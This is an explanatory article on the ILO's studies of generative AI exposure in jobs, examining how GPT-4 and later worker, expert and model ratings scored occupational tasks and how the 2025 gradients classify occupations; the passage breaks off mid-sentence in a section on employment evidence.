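# The ILO's studies of generative AI and jobs: how they measure exposure and separate augmentation from automation

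## What the ILO set out to measure, and how GPT-4 scored the tasks in 2023

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work. In August 2023, *Generative AI and jobs* (Working Paper 96), by ILO researchers Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, gave the first global estimate of how many people hold jobs that generative AI could affect. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or speech on request. In May 2025, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute, to revise the estimate in a second paper with the same main title (Working Paper 140). They added a survey of workers and a review by experts.

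Both papers measure exposure, which is the extent to which generative AI could technically perform the tasks of a job, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Neither forecasts job losses. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025), a journal version of the 2023 study, describes exposed occupations as those that the technology could affect if it were fully deployed, and does not estimate how many new jobs it may create. Frey and Osborne also distinguished potential from prediction in an earlier study of automation, but others have cited that study more than 12,000 times, often to support dire predictions.

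### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Automating one task may leave the job largely intact or remove most of its work, depending on how much that task matters to the occupation. An estimate therefore needs a list of each occupation's tasks and a judgement of how well the technology can do each one. Another method is to track how often job adverts mention AI, but this depends on employers recruiting online, and in many poorer countries most vacancies are never posted there. The ILO researchers therefore used task lists, which are also easy to link to official employment statistics.

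The ILO's figures depend on the assumption that a list of tasks captures a job. The ILO adapted its scoring method from a study of the US labour market, *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) concede that this assumption may not hold. Competent work may require tacit skills that no list mentions, and some tasks can only start once others are finished. The researchers write that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, their exposure analysis would be largely invalid.

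Most research of this kind uses O\*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor. The edition that Eloundou and colleagues used describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. Applying it to other countries requires assuming that a nurse or a bookkeeper does much the same work everywhere. The ILO researchers instead used ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. It divides ten major groups, such as managers or clerical support workers, into 436 occupations at the most detailed level. Its compilers wrote the task descriptions to apply worldwide. The ILO also holds survey data coded to the most detailed level for about 73 countries, so researchers can combine an occupation's score with the number of people who work in it.

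Using ISCO-08 limits the analysis because it lists only 3,123 tasks, with 4 to 14 per occupation and none for the armed forces, and does not show how long each task takes.

### Asking GPT-4 for a score

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored the tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues wrote a script that sent it about 25,000 requests (API calls).

The ILO researchers first had GPT-4 write a definition of about 100 words and name the skill level for each of the 436 occupations, then compared the results with the official text. The two largely matched, but the researchers think ISCO-08 was probably in the model's training data, which makes the match less impressive. Next they had GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for every occupation, 4,360 in all. They wanted the model to do more than recite the official list, and a fixed number of tasks also makes the averages steadier.

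The scoring prompt told GPT-4 to act as "a skills and AI specialist" and gave it one task, the occupation's ISCO code, and whether the job was in a high-income or a low-income country. GPT-4 had to return a single score from 0 to 1, not a range, for the task's "potential automation" with GPT technology, and a justification on the next line. For a high-income country, GPT-4 gave five of the official tasks of a primary school teacher the following scores.

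| Official task | Score | GPT-4's justification, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing lesson plans | 0.60 | It can draft plans, but the teacher knows the pupils' needs |
| Instructing children singly and in groups | 0.30 | It can supply materials, but children need a teacher who is present and adapts |
| Planning and running sports, concerts and excursions | 0.25 | It can help to plan, but cannot run the activity |
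| Maintaining discipline in the classroom | 0.15 | Discipline needs physical presence |
| Taking part in staff meetings | 0.15 | It can summarise, but cannot replace discussion among colleagues |

The prompt defined only the ends of the scale. A score of 0.60 might mean that GPT-4 could do 60% of the planning, that it had a 60% chance of doing all of it, or just that it would help a good deal. The justifications suggest the last reading, because they describe aid and suggestions even though the question was about automation.

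GPT-4 generally gave higher scores to the tasks it had written than to the official ones. For teachers, for example, the five official tasks in the table average 0.29, while the five GPT-4 tasks listed beside them average 0.41. The study attributes this difference to wording. GPT-4's tasks are more generic ("collaborate with other teachers and school staff"), and a vague task looks easier to automate than one that spells out its complications. The study used the official tasks for its results because they belong to an international standard and connect directly to the ILO's employment data, and this choice also lowered the estimates.

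The ILO prompted GPT-4 separately for rich and poor countries, but the scores differed so little that it used the high-income set for the whole world. The small gap is weak evidence that exposure is equal, because GPT-4 was given the same task text both times with only the country label changed. The scores therefore could not reflect differences in the work that people with the same job title do in different places. A later ILO working paper by Gmyrek and Viollaz, based on skills surveys, found that workers in developing countries perform substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even within occupations classed as highly exposed.

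The ILO calculated each occupation's score as a plain average of its task scores, with every task counting the same. Labour force surveys do not record how people divide their hours among tasks, and the division probably varies between countries, so any other weights would have been guesses. With equal weights, an occupation that consists of one long manual task and several short office tasks will look more exposed than it is. Researchers with O\*NET can do a little better, because the database separates core tasks from supplemental ones, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight. Their findings barely changed when they also tried O\*NET's ratings of importance, though they acknowledge that ignoring importance yields some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

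### Clerical work stands apart

In their 2023 paper, Gmyrek and colleagues sorted the scores into four bands: very low (below 0.25), low (0.25 to 0.5), medium (0.5 to 0.75) and high (above 0.75). They put 24% of clerical tasks in the high band and another 58% in the medium band. In each of the other major groups, between 1% and 4% of tasks were in the high band.

To see what the highly exposed tasks had in common, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering algorithm to group tasks with similar embeddings. Five themes emerged: administration and communication, customer service and coordination, record keeping, information processing and language services, and answering inquiries. Most of the examples are unsurprising, such as making appointments, preparing invoices and translating.

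A few of the scores are odd. "Addressing circulars and envelopes by hand" scored 0.80, as did photocopying and faxing, and so did choosing where to fish and plotting a course there. A language model can't do the physical part of any of these tasks. ILO researchers reviewed the scores by hand and found no evidence of bias in one direction, with typing consistently high and work that needs dexterity consistently low. That may well hold for most of the 3,123 tasks, but these odd scores fall in the high band.

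### Consistency is not accuracy

The authors say they were sceptical of the scores. For their main test, they picked five tasks at random and had GPT-4 score each one 100 times. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06, monitoring equipment that cleans metal 0.11, recording patients' health information 0.64, and checking financial documents and keeping library records 0.73 each. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, never exceeded 0.05.

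So GPT-4 gave nearly the same score each time, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Even this small spread matters near a boundary, because two of the five tasks sit at 0.73, and another run could lift either of them over the 0.75 line into the high band. A second test compared the occupational averages with GPT-4's scores for more than 7,500 job titles from national surveys, and the two aligned closely. But GPT-4 produced both sets, so this test also measured consistency rather than accuracy.

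As evidence that GPT-4's scores were accurate, the ILO study cited Eloundou and colleagues, who it said had found "a remarkable alignment" between GPT-4 and AI experts. Their paper reported weaker agreement than this suggests. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, either directly or through software that could be built on top of the model. Depending on how they combined these two kinds of exposure, GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer for between 65.6% and 82.1% of tasks, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.65. The highest percentages can mislead because raters can often agree by chance. For direct exposure, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 80.8% of tasks, but the correlation was only 0.22. Both had marked about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random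 would agree on about three-quarters of tasks. Agreement looked stronger once Eloundou and colleagues averaged the task scores by occupation.

The human labels in the comparison also came from a narrow group, made up of Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, and contract annotators who had reviewed GPT outputs for the company. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this group lacked occupational diversity and that good labels would need people who do the jobs. They had also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to human labels. Their question was about saving time, regardless of whether that helps or displaces the worker, while the ILO's prompt was about automation. Agreement on time savings therefore only partly supports GPT-4's scores for automation.

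### What happens when another model does the rating

Since 2023, several teams have given the same tasks to different language models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico gave three frontier models identical tasks and the field's dominant rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, Northwestern, reports that the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51% depending on the model. Yin, Vu and Persico call the approach circular because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach.

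Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, separated the sources of disagreement. They had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation and measured how closely the rankings agreed after each kind of change, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Running the same model again gave 0.96 for one of Google's models and 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rewording the prompt gave 0.85, and switching to another company's model gave 0.76. The ILO's 100 repetitions therefore captured only the smallest of these three sources of disagreement.

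The nine models agreed much more on which jobs are more exposed than on how exposed they are. The rank correlation between any two models was at least 0.74, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used three models to score almost 18,000 US tasks, likewise reports that the choice of model affects the level of exposure. By contrast, Northwestern's account reports that the models' rankings barely correlated. Part of the difference may come from how the question was asked. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across several levels of exposure. When they went back to the older rubric, which forces a single category, the agreement between one model's ratings and its own earlier ones was only 0.57.

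The ILO study's finding that clerical work ranks highest is more reliable than its figure of 24%. Gmyrek and colleagues provide some direct support for this in their 2025 paper. They had GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 score nearly 30,000 Polish tasks, and all three gave clerical work the densest cluster of high scores. Scores for other work differed enough that the team could not say which model to follow. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), which compares eight models, reports the sharpest disagreement on administrative and clerical duties. The two results are compatible, since models can all give a group high scores overall and still differ on individual tasks within it.

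The ILO has also compared GPT-4 with ordinary people. For *A Technological Construction of Society*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) had GPT-4 answer as an average British resident and rate 580 occupation titles for prestige and social value, then compared its ratings with those of 2,429 people in Britain. The correlation for prestige was 0.92 overall but 0.68 for clerical workers, the lowest of any major group. That may be partly because clerical jobs sit close together on the scale, which makes their ranking harder to match. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings, averaging 54.1 out of 100 against the respondents' 45.9, and its repeated answers varied far less than people's did. Prestige is a different measure from exposure, but GPT-4 gave similar answers each time to a question on which people disagree, so the small standard deviations in the 2023 scores are weak evidence that a panel of humans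 would have agreed.

Comparisons between models can also miss errors that the models share. If every model learned from the same public discussion of what AI can do, all of them may repeat its exaggerations, and as Henseke and colleagues point out, adding more models would not reveal that.

### Why the authors call the result an upper bound

*Generative AI and Jobs*, the ILO's 2023 study, treats its result as an upper bound, an estimate of the most that full adoption could affect, because GPT-4's scores may be too high. It argues that technology experts tend to overrate what machines can do, and that GPT-4 learned from studies that made the same mistake. Earlier studies of automation, for example, gave high scores to sewing garments, yet people still do the sewing because pliable fabric is hard for a machine to handle. Task lists also don't show how jobs with the same title differ, and allowing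 for those differences can lower the scores.

Their other reasons concern adoption. The prompt covered technical feasibility but not electricity, internet access, digital skills, finance, or the cost of labour relative to the cost of the technology. Using high-income scores for every country raises the estimate further. This last point is the best documented part of the argument, and Gmyrek and Viollaz's finding on task content in developing countries supports it.

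These are all reasons to expect the error to run in one direction, but they don't show how large it is. Scores also vary so much between models that a different rater in 2023 could have produced a higher "upper bound" from the same tasks. The bound is also specific to its time. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the scores of Eloundou and colleagues reflect what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023, and that later users have applied them well beyond that setting. The ILO's first scores date from the same period. In the comparison of eight models on public-sector work, older models rated tasks about 0.1 lower on average than their successors did. On the ILO's scale, an increase of that size would move a task scored at 0.70 from the medium band to the high one.

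## How workers and experts corrected the scores in 2025

In 2023 the scores came from GPT-4 alone. For the 2025 index, Gmyrek and colleagues collected ratings from workers and labour-market experts, then gave those ratings to language models as examples.

The team started from Poland's national classification, which covers 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08. The Polish labour ministry updates it regularly, most recently in January 2025. Each Polish occupation belongs to an ISCO-08 occupation, so the team could compare results between the two systems. They consider Poland a reasonable starting point for a global estimate because its income lies between those of the richest countries and the emerging economies. Internet access is wider in Poland than in Japan or France, so they take Poland to represent the upper end of what generative AI could automate.

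The team turned to workers and experts because GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 had disagreed about Polish tasks outside clerical work. Gemini scored most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6. The two OpenAI models used more of the scale, but their scores also differed in places.

### What the workers rated

Rating all 29,753 tasks would have been too much for a survey, so the team drew a sample from each major group. They used the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within five percentage points with 95% confidence:

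n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

They then reduced this number to allow for the limited number of tasks, N, in each group:

adjusted n = n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

The survey sampled 2,861 tasks from the Polish list across all occupational groups. It covered 256 of the 768 tasks for clerical support workers, or a third, but only 368 of the 8,715 tasks for professionals, or about 4%. The scores for professional work therefore depend much more on extrapolation.

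The team recruited 1,640 employed people through an online research panel in Poland. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far generative AI could automate 35 tasks from their own major group. (The questionnaire in the paper's annex gives 15 tasks per person, but the reported total of 57,400 answers implies 35.) The team aimed for 20 ratings per task because ILO statisticians flag results from fewer than 16 respondents as unreliable. It dropped 105 people who answered "I don't know" to most questions, then removed another 1,167 "I don't know" answers from the rest. That left 1,535 people and 52,558 ratings, about 18 per task.

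The team consulted workers for their first-hand knowledge of the work, but respondents mostly rated tasks from other people's jobs. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own job. Major groups are very broad. Professionals, for example, include doctors, engineers and actors, so an engineer might have had to judge "developing one's own artistic concept of a role", a sample question in the paper. The instructions encouraged people to rate unfamiliar tasks from experience and intuition.

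Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. To give everyone a common starting point, the team showed them a short explanation of what it can do, such as write, translate, program and make images. Frequent users still tended to give higher scores, as did respondents who knew the task and those who expected AI to transform their occupation.

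The team considered giving some of these respondents more weight, but decided the groups were too small. They also couldn't tell whether someone who expected a transformation was well informed or just anxious. They used the unweighted average for each task as a starting point for the experts.

### What the experts changed

The experts came from the ILO, NASK, the Polish labour ministry and partner organisations. The team chose them for their knowledge of labour markets and how people carry out tasks. The team expected some familiarity with generative AI but did not require experience in building it, because it was wary of technologists' optimism. This reduces the risk of exaggerated scores, but the experts were not necessarily specialists in what the models could do.

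The experts reviewed 608 of the 2,861 tasks. To choose the tasks, the team divided each major group's tasks into four brackets by survey score, then used embeddings to cluster tasks with similar meanings within each bracket. The team took about a fifth of the tasks in each cluster, but always at least one and at most five, so every task left out was similar to one the experts reviewed.

The experts saw the average survey score alongside each task and entered a new score only if they disagreed. Their review was less independent than a second set of ratings would have been, because people tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, and accepting the existing score took no effort. The two groups may have disagreed more than the recorded scores show.

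Even so, the experts changed the scores substantially. They consistently lowered scores for manual tasks, such as those of craft workers, machine operators and farmers. For clerical and professional work, they raised some scores and lowered others.

### How language models settled the differences

The team then gave both scores for each of the 608 tasks to GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 and had each model propose a final one with a justification. They told the models to consider the task and the current abilities of generative AI, not simply to split the difference. The final score was the average of the two proposals. The paper lists some of the largest revisions:

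| Task | Workers | Experts | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game, including shuffling, dealing and payouts | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing and starting up robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating finances for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of classes held with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

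Welding is an example of why the team wanted a correction. Workers gave it 0.43, perhaps because they had welding robots in mind, although the question was about generative AI. The experts lowered it to 0.05. GPT-4o's output supported the experts' score on the grounds that welding is skilled physical work, which a system like ChatGPT cannot do, and the final score was also 0.05. In the finished index, welders and flame cutters average 0.13 and are classed as not exposed.

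The team tried to stop the models from automatically favouring the experts by describing the workers as people with practical knowledge of the tasks and the experts as people with "more theoretical knowledge of technology and labour markets". But in several of the published justifications, including the one for welding, GPT-4o calls the expert score the "revised score", so the descriptions apparently didn't hide which score was meant as a correction of the other. In all five examples in the table, the final score is closer to the experts' score, though only slightly for the class records. These are cases of extreme disagreement, so they don't show how often the experts prevailed overall.

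The two models' proposals had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 on only three tasks. On those, GPT-4o rated the potential for automation higher, while Gemini's scores gave more weight to human judgement. The team also tried OpenAI's o1, a model built for longer reasoning, and got very similar results. They take the agreement as a sign that models produce similar scores once they have human scores for reference.

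That is a fair reading, but both models started from the same two numbers, and proposals that stay close to those numbers will correlate strongly. Neither the models' scores nor the people's are based on tests of whether an AI system could complete the tasks in a real workplace.

### From the sample to every occupation

The same two models predicted adjusted scores for the 2,253 sampled tasks that no expert had reviewed. To guide them, the team gave them the corrected scores of similar tasks from the same major group and score bracket. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.95, and the team again averaged them.

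The 2,861 corrected scores then became a database of examples for scoring new tasks. For each new task, the prompt included the 50 highest-scoring examples, the 50 lowest-scoring, and the 30 closest in meaning to the task. The team chose this over fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) because fine-tuning costs more and their dataset was small for the purpose. They used this system to produce new scores for the 3,265 task entries in ISCO-08 (some tasks appear under more than one occupation).

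The co-authors compared the results with the 2023 scores and picked out 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than 25% of their earlier value. They voted on which score was more plausible and settled the 64 remaining disagreements through discussion. NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?* describes the expert discussions behind the index as Delphi-style, after a method in which specialists revise their estimates over several rounds.

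The 25% threshold was relative, so a small change to a low score could trigger a review when a larger change to a high score did not. A rise from 0.10 to 0.13 would have triggered one, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.62 would not. Clerical tasks had the highest scores in 2023, so some of their scores could have fallen by almost 0.2 without anyone checking them by hand.

The co-authors' decisions went into a second database of examples. The team used both databases to score all 29,753 Polish tasks, then compared the average score for each ISCO-08 occupation with its average based on the official ISCO-08 tasks. The correlation was 0.92, which suggests the results don't depend much on which of the two task lists the model receives. But the same system produced both sets of scores using the same examples, so an error in the examples would affect both.

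### Testing the scores

The team also tested how well the model could predict scores it had not seen. They withheld 20% of the corrected tasks, had the model score them using the rest as examples, and compared its scores with the corrected ones. The mean absolute error, or average gap between the two scores, was 0.049 for tasks that the experts had reviewed and 0.068 for tasks whose corrected score was itself a prediction. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.80, respectively. The team expected the weaker result for the predicted scores because the test repeats a prediction and compounds its error.

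These errors are small on a scale from 0 to 1, which supports using the model to extend the team's judgements to thousands of other tasks. But the test compared the model's predictions with the team's own corrected scores, so it could not show whether those scores were right. If the team's score of 0.05 for welding were wrong, a model that predicted 0.05 would still count as accurate.

Some evidence comes from outside the scoring process. In *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, a companion report in Polish, Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) matched the index to the occupations of 1,757 workers from a separate survey. Among workers in occupations that are not exposed, 7% said their employer had introduced generative AI tools, compared with 11% in minimally exposed occupations, 12% in the two lower exposure gradients combined and 14% in the two higher ones. Adoption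 rises with exposure, as one would hope, but only by two percentage points between the lower and higher gradients. An employer's decision to introduce a tool also doesn't show which tasks the tool can do.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, compared the scores with what workers in seven countries report doing in their jobs. People in occupations with higher scores use computers more and do less routine manual work. The researchers take this as confirmation that the index is broadly correct. The comparison does support the overall ranking from manual to office work, but it can't confirm that a particular clerical task should score 0.7 rather than 0.5. The researchers describe the scores as measuring "perceived technical feasibility", which is accurate because the scores are built from opinions about what AI can do.

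Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* also lets readers inspect the scores online, down to individual tasks.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

After these corrections, the average score across occupations was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 in 2023, although some scores rose and others fell.

Clerical scores fell in 2025. In 2023, GPT-4 had given scores of up to 0.9 to tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments. Gmyrek and colleagues now consider those scores too optimistic, because two years of experience with the tools showed that many such tasks still need substantial human effort. Clerical jobs are still the most exposed, and data entry clerks have the highest score in the index, 0.70.

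Scores rose for several occupations in software, data and finance. Financial analysts now average 0.62 and web and multimedia developers 0.60, which puts both in the highest gradient. The team attributes the increases mainly to progress in AI. In 2023 people saw language models mostly as text generators, but by 2025 the models could also work with images, audio and video, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software.

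That explanation is plausible, especially for software and multimedia work, but the comparison can't establish it because the team changed the model, the prompt and the human input at the same time. AI didn't become worse at office work, so the fall in clerical scores must come from the new method, and some of the increases elsewhere may too. To separate the effect of better AI from the effect of the new method, the team would have to repeat the 2025 procedure with a newer model and fresh human ratings but no other changes.

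Task scores within each occupation are also much closer together than they were in 2023. Averaging may explain part of this, because each example score combines the opinions of many people and two models, which tends to remove extremes. The narrower spread affects how the index classifies occupations, because an occupation's gradient depends on the spread of its task scores as well as their average.

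### A snapshot from the start of 2025

Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as a static snapshot of exposure at the start of 2025. They used models already on the market at the end of 2024, and the workers and experts judged the tools of that time. ILO research published in March 2026 still relied on the same scores.

Models available in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o or Gemini Flash 1.5, particularly at completing long software tasks on their own. The 2025 average of 0.53 for software developers is therefore probably too low for current models, and the 2025 estimates can no longer serve as an upper bound.

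Updating the index would require new ratings from workers and experts as well as a newer model than GPT-4o. Each prompt contains well over a hundred example scores that reflect what people thought AI could do in early 2025, and a newer model that follows those examples will tend to reproduce the same judgements.

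## How task scores become automation or augmentation

The ILO researchers classify occupations by both the mean and the standard deviation (SD) of their task scores, because two occupations with the same mean can have quite different prospects. Every task in one may be moderately exposed, while in the other generative AI may be able to do a few tasks almost completely and the rest hardly at all.

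### The 2023 rule

In 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond labelled an occupation "automation potential" if its mean task score was above 0.6 and the mean minus one standard deviation was above 0.5. Its task scores are high and close together, so AI could do most of its tasks. They labelled an occupation "augmentation potential" if its mean was below 0.4 but the mean plus one standard deviation was above 0.5. Most of its scores are low, but they vary a lot. They reasoned that AI may take over some of the tasks and leave the rest to people, who can then get more done.

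For example, GPT-4's scores for the five official tasks of a primary school teacher have a mean of 0.29 and an SD of 0.17. The sum is 0.46, so on these five tasks alone the job would miss the augmentation label. If GPT-4 had rated lesson planning as slightly easier to automate, at 0.70 instead of 0.60, the mean would be 0.31, the SD 0.20 and the sum 0.51, and the job would qualify.

A wide spread can also come from very low scores. An occupation with three tasks at 0.45 and one at 0 has a mean of 0.34 and an SD of 0.19. It would count as having augmentation potential even though none of its tasks reaches 0.5.

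The researchers called the occupations between these two groups "the big unknown". A mean score of 0.5, for example, is too low for automation potential and too high for augmentation potential, however the scores are spread. Gmyrek and colleagues (2025) put the big unknown at 16.2% of global employment, more than the other two categories combined.

### Four gradients in 2025

The 2025 paper dropped all three labels and sorted exposed occupations into four gradients, with two further categories below them.

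| Category | Mean | Condition on the spread | ILO description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | 0.6 or more | Mean minus SD is at least 0.5 | Highest exposure, low task variability |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to below 0.6 | Mean plus SD is at least 0.5 | Significant exposure, high task variability |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to below 0.5 | Mean plus SD is at least 0.5 | Moderate exposure, high task variability |
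| Gradient 1 | Below 0.4 | Mean plus SD is at least 0.5 | Low exposure, high task variability |
| Minimal exposure | Below 0.5 | Mean plus SD is above 0.4 but below 0.5 | Low exposure, moderate task variability |
| Not exposed | All other occupations | | |

Gmyrek and colleagues switched to gradients mainly because the "big unknown" category was hard to interpret. The gradients also let them add up all exposed employment and track occupations as they move between gradients over time. Of the 112 occupations they count as exposed, 13 are in gradient 4, 38 in gradient 3, 44 in gradient 2 and 17 in gradient 1.

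The 2025 study still uses the old distinction to explain its new levels, likening gradient 4 to the earlier automation category and gradient 1 to augmentation. Gradients 2 and 3 cover most of the jobs in between, so the 2025 index can rank jobs that the 2023 method left unclassified. But it ranks them by exposure, and whether AI will replace or assist the people in them is as uncertain as before.

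### What the cut-offs do to particular jobs

The 2025 paper lists the mean and SD of each occupation, so readers can check how it reached its category.

| Occupation | Mean | SD | Mean minus SD | Mean plus SD | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.73 | Gradient 4 |
| Secretaries (general) | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.68 | Gradient 3 |
| Software developers | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.60 | Gradient 3 |
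| Car, taxi and van drivers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.51 | Gradient 1 |
| Telecommunications engineering technicians | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Minimal exposure |

Taxi drivers count as exposed and telecommunications technicians do not, although the technicians' mean score is much higher. The technicians' tasks all score close to 0.45, so their mean plus SD is just under 0.5. Lawyers, with a mean of 0.36 and an SD of 0.09, also have only minimal exposure. This rule makes sense if the aim is to find jobs where AI might take over a few tasks, but the resulting categories don't rank jobs by how much of the work AI could do.

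Tiny differences in these numbers can also change an occupation's category. Biologists and related professionals (0.40, 0.10) are in gradient 2, education methods specialists (0.39, 0.11) are in gradient 1, and chemists (0.39, 0.10) have minimal exposure. General office clerks (0.60, 0.10) are exactly on both boundaries of gradient 4. The scoring model's average error on a single task was 0.05 to 0.07. Some of those errors cancel out across an occupation's tasks, but a difference of 0.01 is still too small to mean much.

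The definitions also leave a gap. An occupation with a mean of 0.60 and an SD of 0.11 varies too much for gradient 4, but its mean is too high for any other gradient or for minimal exposure. Read literally, the rules would make it "not exposed". No occupation in the published list falls into this gap, but translators and interpreters, with a mean of 0.59 and an SD of 0.11, would do so if their mean were 0.01 higher.

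The descriptions of variability are unreliable too. Librarians, with an SD of 0.04, are in gradient 3 ("high task variability"), while contact centre salespersons, with an SD of 0.10, are in gradient 4 ("low task variability"). This happens because any occupation with a mean of 0.5 or more also has a mean plus SD of at least 0.5, so the spread makes no difference in gradient 3.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi found in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that a US index is also sensitive to such choices. They varied the weight given to tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. That weight determined whether their index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the one by Eloundou and colleagues, and no data can settle which weight is right. They recommend publishing results under several alternatives. Readers can calculate such results themselves from the ILO's published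 task scores. The ILO team also cautions that its categories show only general trends.

### Can the spread of scores reveal augmentation?

Every task score in the ILO's 2023 and 2025 studies was a judgement of how far AI could automate the task. The researchers did not score augmentation separately but inferred it from the spread of those scores.

Nurski, an economist at the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains in *AI at Work* (2024) that other studies make a similar inference. They treat an occupation as exposed to automation if AI could do many of its tasks, and as exposed to augmentation if it mixes automatable tasks with others, as teaching does. Nurski argues that the distinction is less clear for individual tasks, because most tasks consist of smaller ones. When AI drafts a text and a person edits it, AI has automated the drafting. The person finishes the whole text sooner but doesn't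 edit any faster, so whether this is automation or augmentation depends on how finely one divides the work.

Under the 2023 rule, a job could have augmentation potential only if its task scores were low on average and uneven. This would exclude software developers, whose tasks mostly score around 0.5. Those uniform scores could mean that AI helps with nearly everything they do while they stay in charge, which most people would call augmentation.

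The spread of task scores is still worth looking at because if AI can't do some of a job's essential tasks, the employer needs someone to do them. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the bundle of tasks as a buffer against full automation and give the example of bank tellers. In the 1990s, cash machines took over routine withdrawals and made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and needed more tellers, who did more advisory work and handled more complex requests.

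The tellers' remaining tasks were only part of the reason. Banks also opened more branches, which increased demand for tellers. Without that expansion, the machines could have reduced the number of tellers without automating the whole job. If AI cut the labour needed for a given amount of work by 30%, an employer with 100 workers could produce the same output with 70, and output would have to rise by about 43% to keep all 100 employed. Nobody can tell from the spread of task scores whether customers would buy that much more.

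Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains may mean employers need fewer workers, and that even partial automation could reduce demand for the more exposed occupations unless those jobs take on new tasks. They add that the remaining tasks may not make a sustainable or desirable job. But Merola, Ernst and colleagues note in an ILO brief, *Workers' exposure to AI*, that exposure measures leave out the lower costs and growing demand that have historically helped to create jobs.

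The effect on a job also depends heavily on whether an employer can separate its tasks. In a later ILO review, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that jobs tend to survive when their tasks are hard to separate. They also describe a telemarketing experiment in which AI found potential customers and people did the persuading. The more skilled agents performed better, but the arrangement could put less skilled agents in the same job at a disadvantage because it left them with more of the difficult cases.

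### Rating substitution and augmentation separately

Researchers can also ask about substitution and augmentation directly. For the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Garg, Crosta and Baier had a Google language model classify 18,797 US task descriptions under the conditions of 124 countries. The model first classified each task by whether current technology could take over a meaningful share of the labour. If the technology could, the model labelled the task "substitution only", "augmentation only", "both plausible" or "unclear". "Augmentation only" meant that the technology would mainly make workers more productive while they remained central to the task.

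Substitution and augmentation were both plausible for roughly 45% to 55% of the exposed tasks. Garg and colleagues reserved this category for tasks whose outcome would depend mainly on workers' abilities or on how managers organised the work. Among the remaining tasks, substitution was more common than augmentation in every country. Clerical work leaned towards substitution, while professional and care work leaned towards augmentation.

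This fits the ILO's view of clerical work, but it weakens the case for inferring augmentation from automation scores. If the outcome for about half of exposed tasks depends on management and skills, a formula that uses only automation scores can't determine that outcome.

The comparison is limited because the Atlas covers robots and conventional software as well as generative AI, and its labels also come from a language model. It treats a task as unexposed if technology would help the worker but save little labour, which leaves out some of what people usually mean by augmentation. Garg and colleagues compared their labels with existing exposure measures and with actual use of technology, but neither comparison shows whether firms that adopted the technology replaced workers or kept them.

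### What has happened in exposed occupations

Researchers looking for effects on employment have mostly grouped occupations using the index by Eloundou and colleagues or records of how people use the AI model Claude. Their results therefore show whether exposed occupations in general are losing jobs, but do not directly test the ILO's categories.

The most prominent evidence of a decline in employment comes from US payroll records. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) report in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* that Brynjolfsson and co-authors found a 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, relative to less exposed work, after late 2022. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall in this way. The decline was concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. This distinction is more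 direct than the ILO's because it is based on how people used AI.

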